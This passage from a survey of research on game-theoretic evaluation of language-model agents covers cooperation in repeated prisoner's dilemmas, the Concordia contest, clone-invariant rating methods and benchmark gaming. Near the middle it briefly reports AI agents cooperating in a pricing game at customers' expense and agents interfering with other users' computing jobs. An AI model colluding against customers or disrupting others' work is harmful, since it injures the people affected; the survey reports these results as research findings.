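A player can refuse to forgive in this game without making an error. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten, the last round, so both players should defect then. Since they should defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, nobody can punish a defection in round nine either, and the same argument, called backward induction, applies back to round one. A low cooperation rate in a game with a known end can therefore reflect selfishness, an understanding of the rules, or both.

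In an expanded version of the paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Akata and colleagues also had the models play against people. Prompting GPT-4 to predict its partner's move before choosing its own helped in these games too.

### Tournaments with an uncertain end

Ending each match at random removes the known last round that backward induction depends on. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) did this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, using the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as Piche and colleagues. They told the models the chance that a match would end after each round.

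That chance determines whether cooperating earns more than defecting. Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Cooperating earns 3 in every round, while defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round.

| Chance of ending after each round | Average rounds | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
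| 10% | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |

The two totals are equal when the chance is 50%. A player that cares only about points should therefore be willing to cooperate with this opponent in the first two cases and should defect in the third.

Gemini 2.5 Flash followed this pattern, but GPT-4o mini did not. As the chance of a match ending after each round rose from 10% to 25% to 75%, Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 85% to 77% to 2%, while GPT-4o mini's went from 88% to 87% to 96%. The 96% figure is somewhat inflated because about three quarters of the moves in such short matches are opening moves, which a player makes before anyone has exploited it.

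Each tournament began with 24 agents: two copies of each model and two of each of ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat. Over five phases, every agent played every other, and the researchers then multiplied the number of copies of each strategy by the square of its relative score (its points per move divided by the average). When matches were very short, Gemini grew from two copies to 16, and GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase.

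These population changes are weaker evidence than the cooperation rates. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and they rounded the number of copies to whole agents. A strategy with two copies gains a third copy only if it scores about 12% above average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below average. With a 25% chance of ending, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase. The researchers take this as a sign of balance between the strategies, but rounding could have hidden real differences.

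### Strategies that models write in advance

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) did not have models choose moves at all. Each of four models wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and turned them into computer programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, and a simulation of selection called a Moran process determined which attitude took over a population of 12 agents. The process repeats three steps:

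1. Every agent plays the others, using a random strategy of its own attitude for each match.
2. The simulation draws one agent to copy. An agent that earns twice as much is twice as likely to be drawn.
3. The copy replaces an agent drawn at random.

The simulation stops when all 12 agents share one attitude. In a Moran process, an attitude that earns less can still take over by chance, whereas replicator dynamics describes a population so large that chance averages out. If all attitudes earned the same, each one's probability of taking over would equal its starting share.

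For example, among six aggressive and six cooperative agents with strategies by GPT-5.4 Mini, an aggressive agent scores 1.02 per round against its own kind and 1.08 against a cooperative agent. A cooperative agent scores 1.07 against an aggressive one and 3.00 against its own kind. Over their 11 opponents, aggressive agents average 1.05 and cooperative agents 1.95. The next copy is therefore cooperative with probability 1.95 ÷ (1.95 + 1.05) = 65%. Aggressive agents score poorly because the cooperative strategies retaliate, and one early success adds little to an average over 1,000 rounds.

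The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 runs. With the direct prompt, the model wrote strategies for the game itself. The disguised prompt described a real-world scenario, such as a trade negotiation, and the model then translated its strategy for that scenario into the game.

| Model | Equal start, direct | Equal start, disguised | Aggressive majority, direct | Aggressive majority, disguised |
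|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% | 22% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% | 36% | 60% |
| Equal payoffs | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

In every case, aggression did worse than it would have with equal payoffs, though only barely for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the last column. Random errors helped aggression. When each move had a 10% chance of flipping, populations with an aggressive majority became entirely aggressive in 52–77% of runs, depending on the model and prompt.

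The models wrote aggressive strategies because the prompt asked for them. The test measures how well a model's aggressive strategies do against its cooperative and neutral ones. It provides little evidence of which kind the model would choose, although Zúñiga Bolívar calls the overall result a cooperative bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies did relatively well partly because they were not very aggressive, cooperating 41% of the time even with each other. Each population also came from a single model, so the results do not show what happens when Gemini agents meet GPT agents.

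### Inferring a strategy from play

When a model chooses its own moves, researchers have to infer its strategy from those moves. A common method groups rounds by the previous round's outcome and estimates the model's chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. Suppose an agent and its partner play these eight rounds, where C means cooperate and D means defect.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
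|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | C |
| Partner | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | C |

Rounds 1, 4 and 5 ended in mutual cooperation, and the agent cooperated in the round after each. The next table compares the agent with three known strategies. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if its partner cooperated and switches if its partner defected.

| Last round | Agent cooperated | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift |
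|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 of 3 times | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the partner defected | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the agent defected | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both defected | No data | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Of the three strategies, only tit-for-tat fits. But a more generous version that forgives 10% of defections would also have had a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of retaliating both times, and the game doesn't show what the agent does after mutual defection. A short game can rule out some strategies but rarely leaves only one. Playing against varied opponents makes it more likely that the missing outcomes will occur. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), for example, paired three models with partners that cooperated at random at different rates, and found that the models rarely defected first.

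All four outcomes matter because a simpler summary can mislead. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and reported how often each model cooperated given its partner's last move.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.3% |
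| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 22% |

Affonso likens Claude to tit-for-tat and Gemini to grim trigger, because Gemini almost never cooperates right after its partner defects. That pattern fits both strategies, since tit-for-tat never cooperates then either. The strategies differ when the agent has just defected and its partner has cooperated, and these figures do not show that case separately.

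Behaviour can also depend on the round. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. This difference matters when someone's dealings with an agent are about to end, but averages over all rounds hide it.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses the four probabilities to separate two habits, reciprocity and persistence. Reciprocity is how much more an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, averaged over the agent's own last move. Persistence is how much more an agent cooperates after it cooperated itself than after it defected, averaged over its partner's last move. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. Neither can be estimated from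 the eight rounds above, because one outcome is missing.

In all five models that Han and colleagues tested, persistence exceeded reciprocity, meaning that an agent's own last move predicted its next move better than its partner's last move did. Part of this difference may come from pooling different agents, because the researchers told some to be cooperative and others to be selfish. If half of a pool always cooperates and the other half always defects, persistence in the pooled data is 1, even though no agent reacts to its own past moves.

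### The same game in different units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number only changes the units, so it should not change how a player acts. Han and colleagues tested this with a prisoner's dilemma about a criminal interrogation, in which players try to keep their penalties low. They multiplied the penalties by ten different numbers from 0.01 to 1,000 and had each model play copies of itself in five languages, totalling 10,000 ten-round games. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales.

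| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Each of these ranges is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the change came at the smallest scales, and the models moved in different directions. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative. Averaging the five models gives a range of only 15 percentage points, which describes none of them well.

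The size of the effect also varied about twofold between languages for every model. This variation may come from the prompts rather than the languages themselves, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told the agents to maximise a reward.

When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. This reversal could have happened because the models mistook penalties for rewards. Before scaling, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets 10. If these numbers are read as rewards, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma but the two options swap roles, so a selfish agent would choose the one that the researchers count as cooperation. The researchers' checks confirmed that the scoring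 was right but did not establish whether the models understood the game.

### The Concordia contest

Concordia is a simulation in which language-model agents say in ordinary language what they want to do, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues ran a Concordia contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, and describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025). The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams entered a final agent. Teams could write only the harness, the code around the model, and every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with nine billion weights.

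The contest had five settings:

- **Strike:** Workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough do, everyone's wages rise, but those who keep working don't lose their pay.
- **Haggling:** Fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- **Pubs:** Friends with different favourites want to end up in the same pub, and some pubs close without warning.
- **Villages:** Elders of two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and have to keep their own villagers on side.
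- **Reality show:** Contestants talk and then play small games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

In "resident" mode, most players in a scenario were copies of the entered agent, and a few were unfamiliar characters. This tested whether the copies could keep cooperating and resist exploitation. In "visitor" mode, the entered agent was in the minority and had to work out how the others behaved. The organisers' characters included naive altruists, stubborn players and players who cooperated only if others did.

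Teams in the Concordia contest spent two months practising on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, with new times, places and partners. They rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest result possible in the scenario and 1 the highest. The average score was 0.43, and only five agents clearly beat a standard baseline called the "rational agent".

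The average of 0.43 may understate how well the agents used their opportunities, because some partners could have made the highest result unreachable. The agents more clearly failed to generalise, as several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the new ones. When the five finalists and the baseline played each other, the agent that had led on the new scenarios also came last by the contest's main rating. The winner, previously fourth, looked for common ground among the other players while keeping track of its own expected profit.

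Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities it called for. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents had to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. But the labels largely depended on the setting. Coordination applied only to the pubs, for example, and persuasion to everything except haggling. With five settings, it is hard to tell whether agents lacked an ability or the setting was difficult for some other reason.

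Another limitation is the model, Gemma 2, which is now old and sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. Teams also complained that agents said one thing and did another. The results are therefore better evidence of what a harness could add to a weak model in 2024 than of how current agents behave.

Smith and colleagues published their analysis in December 2025 and released the entrants' code, so others can repeat the contest with a stronger model. They recommend more varied scenarios and forms of communication other than text. Two entrants, Marta Emili García Segura and Emanuel Tewolde, have since led the ShapeLLM experiments and the CoopEval benchmark.

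### Do the scores predict anything?

One objection is that models repeat what they have read about the prisoner's dilemma. Neutral option names do not prevent this, since most of the models Barrie and Törnberg tested recognised a coordination game from its rules. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that the models could not have learned from any text how to play other language models in matches of random length. This rules out a memorised sequence of moves, but the models could still be applying a memorised rule, such as defecting when the game will probably end soon.

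Disguising the game answers the objection better, and the results suggest that recognition matters. In Zúñiga Bolívar's results, aggression won more often under the disguised prompt for all four models. However, translating a trade strategy into the prisoner's dilemma may itself have changed the strategy. Recognition would also matter less if deployed agents recognised the same situations, but the disputes they face, such as one over a shared calendar, rarely come with explicit payoffs.

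Critics also argue that a score depends on the prompt. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 played the same games under different cover stories and cooperated most in stories about friends sharing and the environment. The rules for ending a game may also matter a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time in Payne and Alloui-Cros's longest matches but 28.5% in Affonso's games, most of which had a known end. GPT-4o mini's rates were 88% and 50%. The opponents also differed, so the known end may not fully explain these gaps.

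Testing many framings answers this objection only if researchers report how much the results vary between them. An average over framings can hide opposite effects, as it did for payoff scale. Comparisons between models may still be more stable than cooperation rates, since GPT-4o mini was the more cooperative of the two models in both studies. But these comparisons can become outdated quickly. Affonso found that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50% to 1.5% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%.

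Inconsistent play is partly due to small samples. The strongest models Affonso tested played each combination of game and opponent only once, so more runs would give firmer estimates. But more runs would not make erratic play strategic, and most of the ten-round games that Han and colleagues recorded did not exactly match any of four textbook rules. Having a model write a program to play the game ensures consistent play, but the results then describe the program rather than how the model plays when it chooses each move.

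The objection about payoffs is harder to answer. Points in a prompt are worth nothing to a model, so GPT-4o mini's cooperation in very short matches could be a mistake or a preference for fairness. Telling agents to maximise their score, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did, tests how well they follow that instruction. This helps predict how an agent will behave when its user gives it a similar instruction, but is less useful when the request is vague and the agent has several people to please.

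Testing agents with held-out scenarios and partners worked best. It showed that some Concordia agents had adapted to the practice scenarios, and a public test would not have shown this. But the held-out scenarios were still simulations made by the same organisers, so doing well in them is not evidence that an agent would do well in real markets or offices.

None of these studies compares a model's score with its conduct in use, and results from other experiments give reason to doubt that the score predicts that conduct. Anthropic's agents defected in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but cooperated in a pricing game, at the customers' expense. A proper test would use many models' game scores to predict how agents built on each model will act in a realistic task, such as sharing a computing budget. The scores would be useful if they predicted conduct better than general ability alone does, and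 still did so after the developers updated the models.

Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as cooperation. In the computing-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, for example, the group usually did better when agents interfered with other users' jobs.

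## Rating agents whose results depend on their opponents

A tournament gives a result for every pairing, but people choosing an agent usually want one number per agent. Averaging each agent's results gives such a number, but it can mislead. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played two-player poker, with 20,000 hands for each pairing. Grok 4 came third by average winnings, although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its rank came from large wins in a few pairings, and it beat GPT-5 mini, by far the weakest player, in 90% of their matches. In a tournament without GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 could have ranked lower while playing just as well.

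An agent's average result over a pool of opponents is the right measure if it will meet those opponents equally often. But the pool usually contains whichever models were available, often including several versions from the same company.

### A second copy of scissors

Suppose one agent always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Each agent averages 0 over its three matchups, including a tie with a copy of itself.

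Adding a second copy of scissors changes the averages of rock and paper without changing any agent's skill. Rock ties with itself, loses to paper and beats both copies of scissors, so its average rises to (0 − 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = +1/4. Paper ties with itself, beats rock and loses to both copies of scissors, so its average falls to −1/4.

Elo, the rating system best known from chess, has the same weakness. It gives each player a number such that the difference between two players predicts their results:

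A's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of 91%. Elo is popular because it works even when many pairs of players have never played each other. If we fit it to the full results of the four agents, rock ends up 92 points above scissors, and paper ends up 92 points below scissors. Elo then predicts that rock will score 74% against paper, although rock always loses to paper. One number per player cannot represent a cycle in which each agent beats the next.

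A rating method is clone-invariant if adding an exact copy of an agent leaves all existing ratings unchanged and gives the copy the same rating as the original. The same applies to copies of a task or prompt when those are part of the game. The table shows how five methods rate rock, paper, scissors and a copy of scissors. Without the copy, each method rates the other three equally.

| Method | Rock | Paper | Each scissors |
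|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Elo, relative to scissors | +92 | −92 | 0 |
| α-Rank | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Nash averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deviation rating | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Nash averaging and α-Rank

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging, which rates each agent by its average payoff against opponents weighted by their probabilities in a Nash equilibrium of the metagame, the game in which each player chooses an agent. At equilibrium, rock, paper and scissors each have a probability of one third. Adding a second scissors splits the scissors' third between the two copies, so rock still loses to paper as often as it beats scissors, and its rating stays at 0. Weak agents that no player would choose get no weight.

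That third of the probability can be split in many ways, so the game has many equilibria. Nash averaging uses the one that spreads probability most evenly. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) includes a proof that exactly one such equilibrium exists in symmetric two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

Nash averaging is harder to use outside two-player zero-sum games, because finding a Nash equilibrium can take impractically long and different equilibria can give different ratings. The method can also rate agents against tasks, with one player picking the agent and the other picking the task on which that agent does worst. The ratings then depend on the hardest tasks, including any that no agent can do.

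*α-Rank* (2019) introduced a rating method that works with any number of players and any payoffs. The method models a population in which everyone uses the same agent. Occasionally a random rival appears, and it replaces that agent if it does better. An agent's rating is the share of time the population spends using it in the long run. Rock, paper and scissors each get a third, so the method can rate agents that beat each other in a cycle.

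Copies still affect its results, however. With two copies of scissors in the pool, two agents can displace a population of paper, but only one can displace a population of rock. Paper therefore lasts half as long as rock, and the shares become 40% for rock and 20% each for paper and the two copies of scissors.

### Committing in advance

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first clone-invariant rating method for games with any number of players and any payoffs. It uses coarse correlated equilibrium, which is looser than Nash equilibrium because it lets players coordinate their choices.

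Suppose the two friends in Bach or Stravinsky let a coin flip pick the concert. Before the flip, each decides whether to follow the coin or commit to one concert. If both follow the coin, each earns 2.5 on average. If the other friend follows it, the friend who prefers Bach would average 1.5 by committing to Bach (3 half the time and 0 otherwise) and 1 by committing to Stravinsky. The same holds in reverse for the other friend, so neither gains by committing, and the coin flip is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, which requires the players to choose independently.

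In general, a coarse correlated equilibrium gives a probability w(a) to each combination a of the players' strategies. A player's gain from committing to strategy s is

gain(s) = Σ w(a) × [u(s, a₋) − u(a)],

where the sum covers all combinations. The terms are:

- **u(a)** is the player's payoff when everyone follows the combination.
- **u(s, a₋)** is the player's payoff when they play s and the others follow the combination.

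The probabilities form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player has a positive gain from any strategy. For the friend who commits to Bach, the gain is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1.

### Minimising the largest gain

A strategy's deviation rating is its gain, so no rating is above 0, and a lower rating means that committing to the strategy would cost more. Most games have many coarse correlated equilibria, which can give different gains. Marris and colleagues narrow them down as follows:

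1. Find the probabilities that make the largest gain, across all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Freeze the gains that cannot go any lower. These are the ratings of those strategies.
3. Hold the frozen gains fixed and minimise the largest of the remaining ones.
4. Repeat until every strategy has a rating.

Each round is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Each round freezes at least one gain, so there can be no more rounds than strategies.

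Bach or Stravinsky takes two rounds. With a fair coin, each friend's gain from committing to their favourite is −1. A coin that picked Bach 60% of the time would raise that gain to −0.8 for the friend who prefers Bach, and any chance of the friends going to different concerts would also raise the largest gain. The first round therefore freezes both favourites at −1. Only the fair coin remains, so the second round gives each friend's less preferred concert a rating of −1.5.

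Rock-paper-scissors with two copies of scissors takes one round of adjustment. If both players pick independently and evenly among the four agents, rock's gain is +1/4. Lowering the combined probability of the two scissors from a half to a third, and giving rock and paper a third each, brings every gain to 0.

No other probabilities can give a better result. Each opposing agent beats one of rock, paper and scissors, loses to another and ties with the third, and whatever one player wins, the other loses. The six gains from rock, paper and scissors, three for each player, therefore add up to zero. This means the largest cannot be negative, and if it is zero, all six are. The second scissors has the same gain as the first, so all four agents get a rating of 0.

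### Why the ratings exist, are unique and ignore copies

Ratings always exist because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. They are unique because the largest gain has a single minimum value in each round, even if several sets of probabilities achieve it. There is therefore no need to choose between equilibria that give the same ratings.

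Adding a copy of an agent adds a gain that always equals the original's. The agent and its copy can split probability between them in any proportion, but this does not change which gains are possible, so the procedure produces the same numbers as before.

Marris and colleagues prove several other properties of the method. An agent that does at least as well as another against every combination of opponents never gets a lower rating. An agent that randomises between two others gets a weighted average of their ratings. In two-player zero-sum games, the ratings match those from Nash averaging apart from a constant.

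Marris and colleagues rated language models using a three-player game built from LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. Two players each pick a model, and each earns the difference between its model's score and the other's. The third player picks the task and earns the size of that difference, so it favours tasks that separate the models. Elo and the plain average gave almost identical ratings, while deviation ratings put GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet joint first. Each was good at a different task, such as writing code or summarising. A tie is sensible when no model is best at everything, but it gives little help to someone who has to pick one.

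In another test, Marris and colleagues started with eight random strategies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Both plain averages and deviation ratings moved the population closer to equilibrium in a three-player poker game, but only deviation ratings did so in a negotiation game with partly shared interests. This is modest evidence from small games, and there is no standard measure of how good a rating method is. The main reason to use deviation ratings is their proven properties, which also make them attractive for cooperation data. Tewolde and colleagues use them in CoopEval.

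### Two models and a prompt

On public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, users submit prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers. Anyone can submit similar prompts many times, by accident or to help a favourite model. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) studies how these repeated prompts affect ratings and what developers learn from them.

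In the first simulation, developers always released the model with the highest rating. Each prompt tested a mix of skills, and each model had its own strengths. When developers maximised Elo, they kept improving their models at the skill that happened to be most common among the first prompts and neglected other skills. Adding new prompts that best separated the existing models made the problem worse, because those prompts focused on the skill in which the models already differed most.

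Liu and colleagues' solution is a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, the king picks a model, and the rebel picks a rival model. The king earns between −1 and 1 depending on which model's answer is better, the rebel usually earns the negative of that amount, and the prompt player earns the size of the difference. If the rebel picks the same model as the king, the rebel loses 1, which discourages both from always picking the strongest model. A model's rating is the king's gain from committing to it.

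Marris and colleagues handled multiple equilibria by working with gains alone, whereas Liu and colleagues selected among them. A common choice is the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly, but the result depends on how many copies of each strategy there are. If a player has prompt A and ten copies of prompt B, an even spread gives the copies of B 10/11 of the probability in total. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues devised "affinity entropy", a measure of evenness that treats strategies with the same payoffs as one. A and B then get half each, however many copies of B there are. Liu and colleagues used this measure to select both a Nash equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium.

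They tested these ratings on 17 models' answers to 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging each pair of answers eight times. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen well down the Elo ranking. Under the equilibrium ratings, it stayed first even with 500 copies, although it tied with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo under the coarse correlated version. Equilibria chosen with the ordinary measure of evenness did not give stable rankings.

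Without the added copies, the equilibrium and Elo rankings were similar, with a few models moving one or two places. The method therefore mattered mainly when someone distorted the set of prompts. Gemini's first place is weak evidence of quality, because the same model was the judge and may have favoured its own answers. The number of comparisons is another problem. The test needed 544,000 (136 pairs × 500 prompts × 8 judgements), and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models.

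### When repetition means something

Users may submit a thousand similar coding prompts because they write a lot of code, but a clone-invariant rating ignores how common such prompts are. Suppose model A always wins at translation, model B always wins at coding, and nine of every ten prompts ask for the same translation while the rest ask for code. Model A wins 90% of the time and would serve most of these users better, but deviation ratings rate the two equally because they treat the repeated translation prompts as one.

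The same problem arises with opponents. If 90% of the agents in a market play scissors, rock is the best choice, and its high average score correctly reflects that. The equilibrium describes what clever players would choose, which may differ from what people deploy.

Liu and colleagues point out that ignoring repeated prompts goes against the spirit of voting, where a thousand people with the same opinion should count a thousand times. Voting methods can protect a ranking against copies of a candidate without discounting repeated votes. For example, *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes ranked pairs, a method whose top choice does not change when copies of a candidate enter a classical election. But voting methods count only who won each comparison, not by how much.

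Equilibrium ratings are therefore best when nobody knows how often each opponent or prompt will occur, or when someone may be manipulating those frequencies. A user with reliable records of how often they face each one can weight the results by those frequencies instead.

### Noise and false cycles

The mathematics assumes exact payoffs, but evaluators usually have only estimates from a sample of games, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes. Exact copies can then look slightly different from each other, so the guarantee no longer applies. Liu and colleagues found that near-copies of prompts shifted their rankings only gradually.

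Small errors in scores can also change deviation ratings a lot. Suppose one player picks an agent and the other picks a task that agent does badly on. Agent A scores 0 on both tasks, while B scores −1 on the first and −5 on the second. The procedure rates B at −5. If an error raises A's score on the second task to 0.01, the task player uses only the first task, and B's rating rises to −1. B still ranks below A, so in this example the ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap between the ratings.

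Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried to limit the effect of noise when they rated eight models at Werewolf, a game in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. They used a metagame in which one player picks a role and two others each pick a model. The researchers estimated the probability that one model's true win rate in the role was higher than the other's, rather than comparing win rates directly. This probability is closer to 50% when results are noisy, so noisy roles count for less.

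Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that, over 31,472 games, their equilibrium rating ranked the models in the same order as Elo and two voting methods. The results contained no rock-paper-scissors cycles, which helps explain the agreement. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, so an apparent cycle in a small tournament may be noise. The researchers report that the equilibrium rating separated the top models more clearly, but Elo would have been enough to find the order.

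### Fixed opponents

A clone-invariant rating still depends on which agents are in the pool. If both scissors are removed from the example above, paper always beats rock, and rock's deviation rating drops from 0 to −1 even though rock plays as before. An agent can also get the top rating just by being the best in a weak pool. Tracking progress over years is harder, because companies retire old models and new models never play them.

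One remedy is to use opponents that never change. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against conventional game-playing programs in eight games, including chess, mahjong and poker. The programs for each game are ranked in levels. Level 0 plays random legal moves, and programs at each higher level typically beat those one level below in 70–90% of games. A model moves up when it wins at least half of its decisive games against its current level.

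A new model only has to play the programs on the ladder, so the number of pairings grows in proportion to the number of models. A full tournament, in which every model plays every other, needs 45 pairings for ten models and 190 for twenty. A level also keeps the same meaning over time within each game. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached level 4 or 5 in five of the eight games. In chess, no model won a game against the level at which it stopped, except the smallest models at level 0.

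The choice of opponent can greatly affect poker results. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached the top of the BotzoneBench ladder, whereas GPT-5.2 did not get past level 1. In *Game Arena*, GPT-5.2 won the most money of the ten models and Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost money. Differences in setup may explain part of this reversal, because *Game Arena* used far more hands, showed models their opponents' earlier cards and told them to exploit weaknesses. Even so, a high place on a fixed ladder is poor evidence of how an agent will do against other language models.

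The ladders also depend on the programs available. BotzoneBench had few strong poker programs, and the gaps between its chess programs were too large to distinguish the models well. No comparable ladder exists for open-ended negotiation.

A game's equilibrium can serve as a standard that does not depend on how any opponent is programmed. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) calculated what an equilibrium player would earn in 27 two-player betting games. The strongest models earned that amount, and weaker ones earned less. This method works only for games simple enough to solve, and when a game has several equilibria, it may be unclear which one to use.

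### Developers who train for the test

All these methods rate agents as they are, but developers respond to the ratings. A fixed ladder gives them a reason to train against its particular programs. Clone invariance prevents a developer from gaining by submitting the same easy prompt a thousand times, but it does not prevent them from training a model on the few tasks that affect the ratings.

In *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard analysed this problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Society cares about many tasks, but the evaluator knows only some of them. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by training only for those. They prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best outcome for society while the evaluator is unaware of some tasks.

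One proposal is to draw the test at random from a private set. The developer then has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up, which may include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. A less informed evaluator can therefore encourage broad training, but only if the developer is uncertain about what will be tested. A developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator tests only mathematics and coding has no reason to train for anything else.

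A test with a single random task gives a very noisy score. Averaging k tasks reduces the variance of the score roughly in proportion to 1/k, but also reveals more of the private set. After t rounds the developer has seen kt tasks, and Truong and colleagues' upper bound on the resulting loss is proportional to

kt ÷ (kt + N),

where N is the number of tasks that matter to society. With 400 such tasks and eight per round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds. With one task per round, it takes 400 rounds.

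The evaluator can counter this leakage by finding gaps in the test, for example from users' reports of failures, and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The tasks required eight skills, but the evaluator at first tested only four. The loss from narrow training kept growing over 200 rounds without corrections, but rose and then fell when the evaluator made them, and faster corrections kept it lower. The simulated developer responded perfectly to incentives, while real developers also face engineering limits that may slow them down.

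Generating new games can also keep developers from preparing too narrowly. Shadarevian and colleagues' system creates betting games on demand. They used 50 of these games to rank 12 models over more than 40,000 matches. The ranking predicted how well models did in new games, even after the researchers accounted for general capability. This suggests the ranking measured a skill that carries over to unfamiliar games, though not necessarily to real negotiations.

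Keeping tests private prevents outsiders from checking the questions or the scoring. Corrections also take work. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

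## CoopEval: four mechanisms for cooperation compared

The owner of an online marketplace usually cannot choose which agents join or what their users want from them, but can change the rules for how the agents interact. Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to test which rule changes help selfish agents cooperate. Earlier experiments had mostly tested one mechanism in one or two games. CoopEval tests the same language models in the same social dilemmas under four mechanisms: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts.

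### Four dilemmas and six models

One of the games is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. The other three are:

- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both earn 5 at the top price, but either could earn 6 by dropping to 4 alone. The same reasoning then leads them down to 2.
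- **Public goods game:** Three players each keep or contribute one unit. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and splits them equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own unit. Each player earns 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
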